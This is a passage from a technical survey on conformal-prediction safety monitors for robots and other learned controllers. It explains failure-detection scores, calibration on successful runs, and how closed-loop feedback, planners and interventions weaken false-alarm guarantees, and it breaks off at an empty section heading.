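*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* applies the same nearest-neighbour method to an aircraft whose exact dynamics are unknown. In a simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead from the last three measurements, and the monitor compares this prediction with those made 0.25 s before each of 50 calibration flights became unsafe. Under the guarantee, a later warning counts as a miss, but even 0.25 s gives a pilot very little time to react.

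The researchers repeated the calibration with ten datasets and tested on 500 flights. Without the prediction step, the monitor gave more false alarms at the same δ. The full monitor outperformed every alternative except a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, which amounts to Luo and colleagues' original method. The simpler score seems the better choice if engineers can write down the safety limit, but the nearest-neighbour version is more useful for dangers that only a person or a slow analysis can recognise.

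## Robot failure alarms calibrated on successful runs

A warning system that misses at most 5% of dangers needs at least 19 recorded failures, and they have to resemble future ones. Such failures are hard to collect for a robot arm that folds towels or plugs in cables. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one trained arm failing in six different ways at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at various tilts, or never left the table.

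Successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones, so many robot monitors from 2025 and 2026 share one design. They compute a score at every moment of a run, use successful runs to estimate how high the score normally gets at each moment, and raise an alarm when a new run's score goes higher. Most supervise policies, which here means controllers trained to imitate human demonstrations. Some of these are vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

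### A threshold that varies over the run

The threshold curve is called a functional conformal band because it treats a run's whole score curve as one case. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, build it in steps like these:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into a group A (30%) and a group B (70%).
2. From group A, compute the mean score μ(t) at each time t and a spread σ(t), the largest deviation from the mean at that time after leaving out the most extreme runs.
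3. For each run in group B, find the largest deviation above the mean, in units of the spread: D = the maximum over t of (s(t) − μ(t))/σ(t), where s(t) is the run's score.
4. Take the value of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ among the n values of D. Call it h.
5. During operation, raise an alarm as soon as s(t) exceeds μ(t) + hσ(t).

(Xu and colleagues print the deviation in step 3 as the mean minus the score, which would calibrate the band on unusually low scores. This is presumably a slip.)

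If a new successful run is exchangeable with the runs in group B, its single value of D is at most h with probability at least 1 − δ. When D is at most h, the score stays within the band throughout the run, so the probability of any alarm during the run is at most δ. The method is equivalent to scoring each run by its largest weighted error, with weight 1/σ(t). At δ = 0.05, group B needs at least 19 runs, which makes about 28 successful runs in total.

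For the braking robot, the score could be the one-step speed error. Suppose the mean error is 0.005 m/s while the robot cruises and 0.03 m/s while it brakes, with spreads of 0.015 and 0.09 m/s. If h is 1, the threshold is 0.02 m/s during cruising and 0.12 m/s during braking. A single threshold for the whole run would be 0.12 m/s, which would miss a mismatch that raises the cruising error to 0.03 m/s.

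This works best if every run brakes at about the same time. If the timing varies, braking errors appear at many times in the calibration runs, and the band becomes wide everywhere. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, therefore also try thresholds indexed by the share of the run completed, which a program can use during a run only if it knows how long the run will take. They also try a separate quantile for each moment, which bounds false alarms per moment but not per run.

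Xu and colleagues tested a varying threshold on STAC, an existing monitor that samples 256 candidate action sequences at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous ones. With its original constant threshold, STAC raised alarms after 352 steps on average in the nut task. Successful runs took 151 steps, so a simple time limit would have caught the failures sooner. With a functional band as the threshold, the alarms came after 119 steps. They came earlier in all eight settings tested, but a weighted measure of accuracy rose in five and fell in three.

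As with the one-step error test, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The number of failures a monitor detects depends on the score, and measuring it requires experiments with real failures.

| Score | Computed from | Trained on failures? | A high value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation density | current observation | no | a scene unlike those in successful runs |
| World-model uncertainty | recent states and actions | no | recent events unlike those in successful runs |
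| Latent prediction error | predicted and observed next state | no | disagreement with the learned dynamics |
| Action-conditioned latent features | predicted future states | yes | resemblance to past failures |
| Learned failure score | images or the policy's internal activity | yes | resemblance to past failures |

Only the latent prediction error directly tests the dynamics model. It is the one-step error test applied to compressed image codes.

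### Unfamiliar observations

Xu and colleagues' best-performing score uses a flow model, a network that learns to transform one distribution into another. They train it to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise. The model tends to map an unfamiliar observation to an unusually long vector, so the score is the vector's squared length. The calculation uses neither the action nor the next state.

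They compared this score with several others on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In half of the simulated settings, the camera moved up by 10 cm partway through the run. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. With the best-performing score chosen separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. If exactly 5% of successful runs triggered an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the monitor detected 57% of failures. An engineer who must pick one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The flow score took 0.03 to 0.04 s per step to compute, compared with 1.45 s for STAC.

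The team also changed the scene in the real-robot tests. In one task, they crumpled the towel that the arms had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. In another, they gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill, though it had trained only with white and grey ones. The policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs. But with bands calibrated on the normal scene, most scores performed worse, and in some settings nearly every successful run triggered an alarm. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. The scene had also really changed, so the alarms were correct in that sense, but they were useless for predicting which runs would fail.

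### A world model's uncertainty and its prediction error

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho et al., 2026) compares uncertainty and prediction error on the same model. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steers a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre, and its main failure is dropping a cable. The world model learned only from runs without failures. It reuses a pretrained image encoder from NVIDIA, so it has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. It takes a short history of gripper-camera images, joint states and actions, and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the next image's encoding.

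The uncertainty score is the average of the predicted standard deviations, so the program can compute it before the outcome is known. The error score is the squared difference between the predicted and the observed code. The researchers smooth each score over 50 samples, take its maximum over the run, and use one constant threshold at δ = 0.15.

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms in normal runs |
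|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| World-model prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| Flow score of Xu and colleagues | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 25.3% | 35.3% |

These figures are averages over 32 random splits of 14 normal runs, with half used for calibration and the other half tested alongside nine failures. Ward and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is the more reliable score, since a prediction can turn out right by chance in an unfamiliar situation. That is plausible, but the gap between 95.1% and 87.5% is less than one failure out of nine.

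In a simulation where a controller pushes a T-shaped block, halving or removing the friction generally raised the uncertainty score. The score never uses the next outcome, but it can still respond to friction because the history already shows the block sliding too far. Changing the block's colour from blue to orange also raised the score, even though colour has no effect on the physics, so an engineer can't tell from this score alone whether the dynamics have changed.

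In one recorded failure, the uncertainty score rose before the robot dropped the cable, then returned to normal once the cable was out of view. A monitor therefore has to keep its alarm on after the score first crosses the threshold. The score also rose during three aborted attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data but were not failures. All the methods computed more than nine scores per second, and the world model was the slowest.

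Prediction error did less well in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), which tracks objects as points in the camera image and computes two scores. One is the error of a network that predicts where the objects will move. The other is a geometric score that needs no training. It measures how far each object is from its path in the successful demonstrations, and whether the objects move together as usual. After calibration, the geometric score had a Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for a perfect detector, 0 for guessing) of 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, compared with 0.35 and 0.57 for prediction error. Prediction error did better only on waste sorting on a conveyor belt, where objects move all the time. Many failures in the other tasks were misplaced or wrongly chosen objects. An object can move normally and still end up in the wrong place, which may be why a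 model of motion helped so little.

### Scores learned from past failures

If some failed runs are available, a network can learn to recognise failure directly, while the alarm threshold still comes from successful runs alone. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for long tasks, such as taking hot dogs from a refrigerator and cooking them in a microwave. Its world model predicts the codes of future images from recent images and the policy's next planned actions. A second network converts the sequence of predicted codes into a failure score between 0 and 1. This network is trained on whole runs labelled "success" or "failure", without any label for when things went wrong.

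Foresight uses a dynamics model but never subtracts a predicted code from an observed one, so its score measures resemblance to past failures. The second network might detect a mismatch between the two indirectly, from how successive predictions change, but only if such mismatches preceded failures in its training data.

| Benchmark | Average steps per successful run | Balanced accuracy, Foresight | Best other method | Method of Xu and colleagues, adapted |
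|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The advantage is clearest on the longest tasks, where the adapted method of Xu and colleagues performed close to chance. On real robots, a version that ignored the history and judged each moment separately had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.79 to 0.93 for the full version. One evaluation takes about 184 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, nearly all of it for the world model. That is acceptable for a policy that plans 16 steps at a time, but too slow for fast reactions.

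Liu and colleagues examined which part of such a prediction is useful. Their monitor combines a detector that evaluates the current image with a predictor that estimates the detector's internal code after the planned actions. They scored it on a measure that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms, where a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. A predictor trained only to forecast the code accurately scored 0.493, no better than never raising an alarm. Training it only on failure labels gave 0.642, and combining the two objectives gave 0.683. The planned actions also mattered, since swapping them with actions from other runs of the same task lowered the score from 0.683 to 0.618.

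Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, the complete monitor had an average balanced accuracy of 0.80. On average, the first alarm came 41% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%. Balanced accuracy was also 0.80 across three tasks on a real robot. The detector takes 9.7 ms, and the predictor adds about 14 ms to each query of the policy. Either part can raise the alarm, and each has its own threshold at level δ, so the false-alarm rate can reach 2δ.

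Park and colleagues instead train a network to score failure from the internal activity that the vision-language-action policy already computes. Most moments of a failed run are normal, so labelling them all "failure" would train the network on mostly wrong labels. Their training rule only requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin. A second rule requires scores in a failed run to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. For one policy, the sharpest rise came 42% of the way through failed runs on average, close to the 40% at which a language model placed the start of the failure in the videos. With thresholds at δ = 0.15 to 0.25, balanced accuracy was 0.85 on tasks from the training data and 0.83 on new ones. It was 0.91 to 0.97 on a real arm. Computing the score takes about 1 ms per step, while judging the images with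 a separate vision-language model took 2.3 s and was less accurate.

### How much of the guarantee is left

Most of these papers claim a bounded false-alarm rate, but several departures from the proof weaken that guarantee. In the smallest departure, Xu, Park, Zhang and their colleagues all describe h as the plain 1 − δ quantile, without the "+ 1" for the new run. Rolland and colleagues also omit it, but they acknowledge this and call their level approximate. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correction hardly matters for the half of the bands whose width comes from 500 to 700 successful runs, and it matters only slightly for the other half, which use 70 to 90 runs.

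It matters more on their real robots, where 12 to 23 runs set the width at δ = 0.05. Five of the eight setups had fewer than 19 runs, so the only valid threshold would have been infinite. With 12 runs, a new successful run exceeds even the largest calibration value with probability 1/13, or 7.7%. The bigger problem is that the true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, and it would be above 10% for more than a quarter of sets of 12 independent runs.

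Foresight departs further from standard conformal calibration. Zhang and colleagues compute the mean, spread and quantile from the same successful runs, which makes the calibration deviations too small. For each method and benchmark, they also choose the δ with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, from 15 values between 0.02 and 0.90. This choice requires labelled failures, and the conformal guarantee assumes a δ fixed in advance. For ManiSkill-Long they chose 0.02, which requires at least 49 calibration runs, but their data split leaves only about ten successful ones. The balanced accuracies are still useful for comparing methods, but δ = 0.02 can't be read as a false-alarm rate of 2%.

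Rolland and colleagues average their main calibrated results over values of δ from 0.80 to 0.95. At those values, the guarantee would allow an alarm in most successful runs. They also note that the observed alarm rate doesn't match δ, since the band flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps at δ = 0.05 and 10% to 15% at δ = 0.99. But δ limits the share of successful runs with any alarm, not the share of steps flagged, so these figures don't show that the band failed.

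The most serious departure from exchangeability is that conditions differ between calibration and use. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their approach violates exchangeability. Taking one maximum per run deals with the dependence between time steps, but the operator's habits, the lighting and the wear on the robot still change from week to week. Park and colleagues write that exchangeability holds only "approximately" when they calibrate on some tasks and test on others.

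A new policy can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.94 when trained on runs of a policy called π0.5 and tested on one called ACT, but 0.56 when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from a mistake, for example by going back for a toy it missed, while ACT usually fails after one. A detector trained only on ACT would then flag a recovery as a failure.

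In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for such changes by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. They don't assume that these runs are exchangeable with the others, so the result has no conformal guarantee for a new scene. On a real arm, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. Declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so only the second policy's monitor did better than that.

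Xu and colleagues' remedy is to collect successful runs in the changed scene and build a new band from them. This restores the basis for the false-alarm guarantee, but it also makes the change count as normal. With a band built from a robot's successful runs on a wet floor, for example, braking errors of 0.2 m/s no longer raise an alarm. An engineer who wants to detect the wet floor has to keep running the dry-floor band as well.

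## Why closed-loop control breaks exchangeability

A robot's controller can make the model's new prediction errors differ from the calibration errors even if the floor, the task and the cameras stay the same. The controller determines which states the robot reaches and which actions it takes, so any change to the controller also changes the data.

### What a frozen loop guarantees

Feedback alone does not break exchangeability. Suppose the engineer freezes the model, the policy, the monitor and the shield, collects calibration runs with all of them active, and scores each run as one case. The outcome of a run then depends only on external conditions, such as the starting position, the floor and the sensor noise, and on any random numbers the planner draws. If these come independently from the same distribution every time, the runs are independent and identically distributed, however complex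 the feedback within them, and the rank argument applies to the next run. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a score of this kind for robots that move among other agents, taking the largest prediction error over the whole run for each look-ahead time.

The "frozen" condition excludes a model that keeps learning, a map that carries over from one run to the next, and a planner that uses a threshold computed after the calibration runs. It still allows a new alarm threshold if the alarm only writes to a log, because no action depends on the alarm. The bound on false alarms holds even if the alarm stops the robot, because the alarm changes nothing in the run until it first sounds.

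### Steps within a run

The exchangeability condition applies to whole runs because the steps within a run depend on each other, and a controller adds to this dependence. Suppose the robot brakes only lightly for half a second after any large speed error. A large error followed by several small ones is then common, while the same errors in reverse order are rare. Shuffling the steps changes the probability of the sequence, so the steps are not exchangeable. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) describes the same problem in clinical trials and online advertising, where each decision depends on all earlier results.

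Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, calculate how much such dependence can reduce coverage. They assume a Markov chain, in which the next state depends on the past only through the current state. Its mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. With n calibration steps and mixing time t, coverage can differ from its target by an amount of order √(t ln n / n). If t is 100 steps, this formula gives 0.30 for 10,000 calibration steps, which makes a 95% target meaningless, and 0.04 for a million, which take 28 hours to collect at ten steps per second. These figures leave out constant factors, and the actual loss may be smaller.

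Keeping only one calibration step in K reduces the gap to order t/(n ln n), and Zheng and Proutiere find that it hardly affects the size of the prediction regions. But if K is 500, 10,000 steps leave only 20 cases, one more than the minimum for δ = 0.05. The method also requires a process that settles into a steady pattern. A machine that works all day can meet this requirement, but a braking run ends too soon, so there it is still better to treat each whole run as one calibration case.

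### A new policy in an unchanged world

The robot that brakes in 10% of its steps had 95% coverage overall because its threshold covered all of the other steps and half of the braking steps. Suppose an engineer installs a policy for a more crowded hall, and the robot now brakes in 40% of its steps. The threshold then covers 60% + 20% = 80% of steps, so the false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 20% although neither the model nor the floor has changed.

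Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with a published world model that predicts features of the next camera image. Their data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 runs of a real robot arm that picked up, pushed and folded things. They kept the model fixed and changed only how often each transition occurred, so that small movements were common in the calibration data and large movements, which the model predicts less well, were common in the test data. The target coverage was 90%.

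| Total variation distance between calibration and test data | Lowest coverage possible at that distance | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90.2% |
| 24.6% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| 46.4% | 43.6% | 69.0% |
| 63.7% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

The middle column is the target minus the distance. Under the strongest shift, an alarm at this threshold would have gone off on 45% of steps. The experiment resampled recorded transitions, so it could not include states that never occurred during calibration, which a new policy often reaches.

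Mittal and Gupta also split the shift into two factors: how much more often the new policy reaches a state, and how much more likely it is to choose a given action there. If the robot comes within 1 m of the wall three times as often, and is twice as likely to brake fully when there, then full braking near the wall is six times as common. An engineer who knows both policies can calculate the second factor but has to estimate the first, because it depends on everything the robot did earlier in the run.

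Some methods rely on the shift being small. *Pixels to Proofs* calibrates its error bounds on the same expert runs that trained its models, on the grounds that their transitions resemble those during planning. That may be true if the planner imitates the expert closely, but resemblance is a weaker condition than exchangeability. Models also tend to make smaller errors on their training runs than on new ones.

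The procedural remedy is to collect new runs after every policy change. At δ = 0.05 this takes at least 19 runs per software version, or 59 if the engineer wants 95% confidence in the actual threshold. A team that adjusts its controller weekly would spend much of its time recalibrating.

### Planners select optimistic errors

A planner compares many candidate actions and picks the one with the best prediction. Suppose ten braking plans would all really leave 0.35 m to the wall. The model's errors for the ten plans are independent, and each has a 5% chance of being more optimistic than the bound. The planner picks the plan with the largest predicted distance. Since the true distances are equal, this is the plan with the most optimistic error, and it exceeds the bound whenever any of the ten does. The probability is

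1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 100 plans, the chance that at least one has an error above its 95% bound is 99.4% if the errors are independent. The bound still covers 95% of all plans, but a much smaller share of the plans the robot carries out. Choosing the best-looking plan introduces a bias even if the errors average zero across all plans. If the errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the best-looking of ten plans is on average 4.6 cm worse than predicted.

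The example is an extreme case. Real candidate plans differ in quality, and if one is better than the rest by more than the model's errors, the planner will usually pick it because it is actually better. Errors are also rarely independent, since the model makes mostly the same mistakes on ten similar plans.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about prediction error in general. A planner's performance depends on the gap between predicted and true cost for the candidate plans, especially the chosen one, and a low average error on recorded data doesn't bound that gap. If the gap is at most g for every candidate, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2g higher than the best candidate's, because the model can underestimate the chosen plan's cost by up to g and overestimate the best one's by up to g.

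It is less clear how much planners exploit such errors in practice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return (the total discounted reward) of each executed plan with its actual return. Every planner overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The paper attributes this mainly to its estimate of rewards beyond the planning horizon, which it deliberately fits to better-than-average outcomes. Following the model's gradients, which might be expected to expose more of its errors than sampling plans at random, made little difference. The purely gradient-based planner overestimated the return most at 20 and 30 steps, but only by a small margin, and a version that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

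Choosing between whole policies also introduces selection bias. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. Conformal sets can describe the actions of a fixed policy, but using those sets to choose the policy voids their coverage guarantee.

An engineer can account for selection by making the bound hold for all candidate plans at once. Allowing each of ten plans a miscoverage of 0.005 keeps the total at most 5% and requires at least 199 calibration cases. A planner that samples 1,000 plans would need at least 19,999. Alternatively, the engineer can treat each planning problem as one case and use the largest error among its candidates as the score. Nineteen problems are then enough, but the engineer has to run all ten plans in each problem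 from carefully reset starting points, and those 190 runs are realistic only in a simulator.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, apply the same idea to policies. They estimate how far any candidate policy's true risk could exceed its estimated risk, add that margin to every estimate, and choose only among candidates that remain below the risk limit. Because they estimate the margin by resampling, the guarantee holds only as the sample size goes to infinity.

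Running the frozen planner and scoring only the plans it carries out takes less work. The calibration errors then already include the selection effect, and 19 runs are enough. But the resulting threshold applies only to that planner. If someone later raises the number of candidates from 10 to 100, the planner will select plans with more optimistic errors, and the threshold will be too low.

### Interventions hide outcomes

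When a shield stops the robot, as when a warning makes a driver brake in time, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise, so nobody learns whether the alarm was right. The engineer can still measure how often the shielded robot violates its requirement, because every run has a recorded result, but the missing outcomes are a problem for recalibrating the prediction of what the controller would have done by itself.

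Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 runs the unshielded robot would end up more than 0.25 m closer to the wall than predicted. The shield stops 60 runs, including 40 of those 50, so only 10 of the 940 runs that finish normally, or about 1%, have an error above 0.25 m. A 95% bound computed from the finished runs is too small because the shield removed most of the large errors from the data. If the engineer installs this bound, the shield will act later than before.

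Treating every stopped run as an infinitely large error would be safe, but here it makes the threshold infinite. At δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest of 1,000 scores, and only 940 are finite. The threshold is finite only if the fraction of runs the shield stops is below about δ. Otherwise, the engineer again needs runs in which nothing responds to the alarm, and outside a simulator these expose the robot to the hazards the shield is meant to prevent.

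This problem affects one-step prediction errors less. The model can predict the next state for the action the robot carried out, including an emergency stop, so the program can compute an error at every step. Only the actions the shield replaced have no recorded outcome.

An intervention also changes the outcomes that do occur. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) illustrates this with a bank that lends to applicants whose credit score is above a cutoff, where the loan itself alters the chance of default. If the bank moves the cutoff, the decision changes only for applicants between the old and new cutoffs, so the distribution of outcomes shifts by at most the share of those applicants times the effect of a loan. The same calculation works for a shield that brakes when the predicted distance is below 0.42 m. If an engineer raises this cutoff to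 0.50 m, 10% of runs have a predicted distance between the two values, and braking changes the chance of a violation by at most 50 percentage points, then the distribution shifts by at most five percentage points.

### People and other robots react

A person, unlike a wall, responds to the robot. A pedestrian may keep walking if the robot slows down early, but jump aside if it brakes late. Errors in predicting the pedestrian's path then depend on how the robot drives. Binny and Dixit call this "endogenous distribution shift" because it originates in the system's own controller. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) doesn't treat the general case where the distribution of pedestrian paths depends on the robot's own state.

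*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) simulates a car passing a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away more strongly as the car gets closer, but the predictor assumes the pedestrian walks straight. A tube around the predicted path is meant to contain 90% of real paths. A tube calibrated without the car's influence had a radius of about 0.54, and its coverage fell to near zero. The paper's method, which accounts for the pedestrian's reaction, settled at a radius of about 0.78 and kept its coverage.

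Coverage probably collapses so completely because the simulated pedestrians all react in the same way, with little random variation. Once their reaction exceeds the tube's radius, almost every path leaves the tube. These pedestrians leave it by moving away from the car, so the loss of coverage doesn't mean that the car hits anyone. Coverage would presumably fall more gradually for a group of people who react in different ways.

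In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. The naive method, which ignores the effect of policy changes, did not lose coverage this time, and all four methods avoided every collision. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had trained among careful neighbours and hardly changed their behaviour. So how much coverage is lost depends on how strongly others react, and the engineer can measure that reaction only by running the final controller among them.

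### The bound changes its own errors

When a planner uses the conformal bound as a safety margin, the bound affects how the robot drives, the driving affects the errors, and the next calibration turns these errors into a new bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that, as a result, a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data.

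Suppose a robot with a small margin brakes late and hard, which its model predicts poorly, while a large margin makes it brake early and gently. With margin C, the 95% error bound is 0.30 − 0.5C metres. The engineer starts without a margin and recalibrates after each round.

| Round | Margin in use (m) | Margin that would give 95% coverage (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
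| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The margin approaches 0.20 m, where recalibrating gives the same margin again, but it is too small in every odd round. In round 3, coverage is too low even though the engineer has just calibrated on fresh data, because the new margin makes the robot drive more aggressively than it did when those data were collected. If the errors responded more strongly to the margin, with a bound of 0.44 − 1.2C, the margin would never settle, going from 0.25 m to 0.14, 0.27, 0.11 and 0.30 m.

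Binny and Dixit use this kind of repeated recalibration and prove when it converges. One constant limits how much the bound changes when the distribution of runs changes, and another limits how much the distribution changes when the bound does. If their product is below 1, each round brings the process closer to a single stable distribution. The second constant exists if the planner responds smoothly to its margin. A planner that suddenly switches from passing a person on the left to the right may not satisfy this condition. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal planners.

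Convergence does not guarantee coverage in the rounds before it. In the car simulation of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, plain recalibration had almost no coverage in the early rounds, and coverage recovered once the radius stopped changing. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes coverage at convergence from coverage in earlier rounds in its review of previous work. Repeated recalibration also takes a lot of data, with 1,000 runs collected per round in the car study. Some methods enlarge the bound before each policy update to keep coverage in every round, and others adjust it online and control only the long-run frequency of misses.

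### Feedback covariate shift and performative shift

Two concepts from statistics describe most of these failures. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. For a dynamics model, the input is the state and action, and the outcome is the next state. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define feedback covariate shift as the case in which the earlier data themselves determine the new inputs:

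1. Nature produces independent training data from one distribution.
2. These data determine a new distribution of inputs, for example through a model that an optimiser uses.
3. The test input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome follows the same law as before.

The main example is protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins is used to choose new ones with better predicted properties. The training data affect which proteins are chosen, but not how well each protein works.

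If the engineer trains the model on one part of the data and calibrates on another, the model is fixed before calibration, so the calibration data do not influence the new inputs. Ordinary covariate shift remains. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend this split when data are plentiful. If a planner uses the calibrated threshold as a margin, however, the feedback returns because the calibration data influence the next action. Guo and colleagues treat the harder case of many rounds, in which each policy depends on all the data that earlier policies collected.

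Under performative shift, deploying a predictor can change the outcomes as well as the inputs. *Performative Risk Control* (2025), an early attempt to combine this idea with conformal methods, credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with the framework, which assigns each predictor f a distribution D(f) of the data that appear when f is in use.

| Cause of lost coverage | Feedback covariate shift | Performative shift |
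|---|---|---|
| Dependence between steps | no | no |
| New policy | yes | yes |
| Selection by the planner | yes | yes |
| Outcomes hidden by an intervention | no | only the change in outcomes, not the missing records |
| Reactions of other agents | only if state and action explain the reaction | yes |
| Bound that changes the policy | yes, if only the inputs change | yes, if the bound counts as part of the predictor |

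Which concept fits a reacting pedestrian depends on the model's inputs. If they include the car's position and speed, the pedestrian may follow the same law as before, and only the situations change. If the predictor leaves out the car, as in the simulation, the same walking history leads to a different path. The same input also leads to different outcomes if pedestrians learn over several weeks that the robot always gives way, because no single state records what they have learned.

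Mahrous and Di Pietro study whether coverage can hold at a performative equilibrium, where retraining on the data that a predictor produces returns the same predictor. They assume that changing the predictor by a distance d shifts the data by at most L × d in total variation. In their simplest example, the predictor is a single number θ and the average outcome is a + Lθ. The equilibrium is the θ that equals the average outcome it produces, θ = a/(1 − L). At L = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in estimating a becomes an error of 0.1 in the equilibrium. Keeping the equilibrium error to 0.01 requires estimating a ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as much data. In general, the data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much as L = 0, and L = 0.7 about 11 times as much.

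If L is 1 or more, no method with a limited sample can guarantee, for every system with that L, both coverage at equilibrium and a region that excludes anything. The proof uses two worlds that look almost the same under any one predictor. In one, outcomes are always slightly higher than predicted, and in the other they are always slightly lower. Repeated retraining pushes the predictor to opposite extremes in the two worlds, but the sample is too small to determine which world is real.

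The result is less discouraging for a robot than it sounds, because it concerns an equilibrium the system has not reached yet. An engineer who fixes the predictor and then collects fresh calibration data gets the full target coverage for that predictor at any L. In a credit-scoring simulation built on real applicant data, the coverage of a bound calibrated on historical records fell well below its 90% target as applicants adapted more strongly to the scores. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to the target, but the intervals were much wider. However, Mahrous and Di Pietro let the data depend only on the predictor, not on the conformal threshold, so a planner that uses the threshold as a margin still has to wait until the margin stops changing.

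### Controller or changed physics?

For a mismatch detector, every loss of coverage caused by the controller is a source of false alarms. The overall number of large errors can't separate them from real changes. If every braking step on a wet floor exceeds the threshold, the robot with the old and the new braking habits gives these alarm rates:

| Policy and floor | Alarms while cruising | Alarms while braking | Alarms overall |
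|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, dry | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| New policy, dry | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Old policy, wet | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| New policy, wet | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The new policy on a dry floor raises twice as many alarms as the old policy on a wet one. Comparing braking steps only with other braking steps removes the effect of the policy and makes the effect of the wet floor clear. *WATCH* (Prinster et al.) includes a correction of this kind. When its input monitor detects a change, it reweights the old scores to match the new inputs, so a robot that just brakes more often need not trigger an alarm. This works as long as the calibration data contain enough states similar to the new ones.

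If the engineer knows exactly how the controller chooses its actions, a stricter test from Nair and Janson can check whether the response to an action has changed over time. The test generates reordered versions of the record and weights each by how likely the controller would have been to choose its actions in that order. If the physics is constant, its unknown probabilities cancel, and the weighted share of versions that look at least as unusual as the real record is an exact p-value. The test accounts for all of the controller's choices, but it may have little power for a robot. Position and speed can't jump, so few reorderings of a braking run are physically possible.

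A simpler check is to reinstall the old policy for a few runs. Its original threshold applies again if everything else in the loop is also back in its old state. If the threshold's true false-alarm rate is 5% per run, alarms in at least two of three runs would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so they suggest that the floor or the robot has changed. The old policy may be dangerous on a changed floor, so the test should begin at low speed.

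None of these checks separates the causes completely. A new route may take the robot through a puddle that was always there, and if the state doesn't record wetness, this looks like a change in the physics. A more aggressive policy can also wear down the tyres. The controller has then actually changed the dynamics, and reinstalling the old policy will not return the errors to what they were before.

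## Adaptive conformal inference during deployment

Collecting new calibration runs after every change of policy or floor takes time, and the old threshold may be wrong in the meantime. Adaptive conformal inference widens the region after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit while the robot drives. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved that this controls the long-run frequency of misses for any sequence of data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) builds the same update into a shield.

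### The update rule

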